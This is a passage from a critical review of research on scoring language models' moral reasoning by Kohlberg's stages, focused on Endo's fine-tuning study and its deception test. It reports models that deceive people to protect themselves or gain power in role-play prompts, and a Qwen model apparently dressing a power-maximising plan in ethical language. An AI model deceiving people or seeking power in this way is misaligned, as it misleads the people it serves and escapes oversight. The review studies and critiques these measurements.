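If models have only learned to talk like people at Stage 6, then more training in that kind of talk shouldn't make them behave better. Endo (2026), in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, set out to show the opposite. He argued that developers should not average everybody's moral preferences but should train models on the most mature reasoning available, which he took to be Kohlberg's Stage 6. The method works like this:

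1. GPT-4o writes 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, on subjects from environmental justice to the government of AI, and an expert on adult development checks them.
2. The model that Endo wants to train answers each dilemma in its usual way, then rates its own answer on Kohlberg's scale.
3. A language model rewrites the answers to appeal to universal principles such as justice and human dignity, and experts check that these are good examples of Stage 6. (GPT-4o produced the ones used in training.)
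4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the 50 rewritten answers.
5. Further training teaches it to prefer each rewritten answer to its original one.

Two reviewers trained in Kohlberg's scoring then rated the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. Endo tested behaviour with 40 prompts that asked a model to play a character who was allowed to deceive people to protect itself or gain power. An answer counted as deceptive if it went along with the prompt, and as non-deceptive if it refused or turned the request towards something ethical.

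| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

Lenient judges and famous stories probably explain only part of the models' high scores in Kasat's study. Endo's human reviewers scored models on new dilemmas and, before training, put GPT-4o at 4.9 in English and Qwen3-32B at 4.8, not far below the AI judges' scores of 5.2 and 5.0.

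Every model reached a higher stage after training, but their behaviour didn't change in the same way. GPT-4o's deceptive answers fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The 80% reduction that Endo emphasises is the Japanese result, in the language of the training dilemmas. The Llama models still gave deceptive answers to most of the prompts. (An earlier summary, *Vertical Moral Growth* (2025), reported "catastrophic forgetting" in the larger one, which means that new training damages what a model had learned before.)

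Endo's most alarming claim is that training taught the Qwen models to justify deception in ethical language. The larger model's rate rose from 22.5% (9 answers) to 37.5% (15 answers), which could easily be chance. In the example he quotes, the model is asked for a plan to maximise its power, and it proposes to build on "universal ethical principles" and promote the ethical use of AI together with humans. Endo reads this as a disguised bid for influence, but it could also be an attempt to turn a bad request into a harmless one, which would be non-deceptive under his own criteria. Two reviewers classified the answers, but Endo didn't measure how often they agreed.

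Endo thinks GPT-4o did better because its fine-tuning changed more of the model. He infers that OpenAI's service adjusts all of a model's parameters, whereas the method he used for Llama and Qwen adjusts only a small set of added ones. But the models also differed in other ways, and GPT-4o had written the dilemmas and answers it was trained to imitate, which may have made them easier for it to learn. Endo acknowledges both problems and says that a fair comparison would train every model in the same way.

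Even the success with GPT-4o doesn't show that Stage 6 was responsible, because Endo had no comparison set with reasons from another stage. Fifty careful answers that appealed to the law, or simply to honesty, might have reduced deception just as much. Although the four constitutions that Del Pinal and colleagues tried were different, all of them made harmful replies much rarer, so training on any thoughtful, well-behaved character may be enough.

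A better experiment would keep the 50 dilemmas and the choices the same and vary only the reasons. One copy of the model would learn that a company should admit a leak because its customers have a right to know. Another would learn that it should because the law requires it, and a third because its customers would feel betrayed. If the first copy later deceived people less than the others, the stage of the reasons would be a plausible explanation. The researchers would need far more than 40 prompts to detect a small difference, and they would need to keep the answers similar in length and tone.

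(Two entries in Endo's reference list carry notes describing them as "plausible", apparently left over from an AI writing tool. This doesn't affect the measurements, but it is a reason to want somebody else to repeat them.)

### A stage without a history

Placing a person at one of Kohlberg's stages implies that the person went through the earlier ones. Language models "have no childhood", as *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, so a model's rating of itself on Kohlberg's scale describes only its answers.

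Kasat and colleagues looked for development by comparing small models with large ones. But comparing 13 models of different sizes is more like comparing 13 adults than following one person as they grow up. Researchers looking for something like development would have to score the same model at many points during its training. Early in training, a model can't produce a coherent answer, so some of the lowest scores would reflect its poor command of language rather than its moral reasoning.

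The fact that a language model hasn't passed through Kohlberg's stages in order doesn't prove that it can't reason morally. Kohlberg was describing people, and a model might learn to reason well about rights by reading arguments from every stage at once. If it did, then moral reasoning wouldn't always require Kohlberg's sequence, and it would be odd to call the model's reasoning fake because it had skipped Stage 3.

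Researchers can test the reasoning more directly by checking whether a model can identify which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that the usual dilemmas make this too easy, because they contain little except morally relevant facts. The paper therefore adds scenarios in which a model must find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, or recognise that it needs more information.

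Another test is whether a model ranks moral principles in a consistent order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models to choose between violations of seven moral principles. If a model ranks cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disobedience, it should also rank cheating as worse than disobedience. Several models' choices were not consistent in this way. A model could fail this test and still get Stage 6 for every answer, because a judge who scores one answer at a time doesn't see conflicts between answers.
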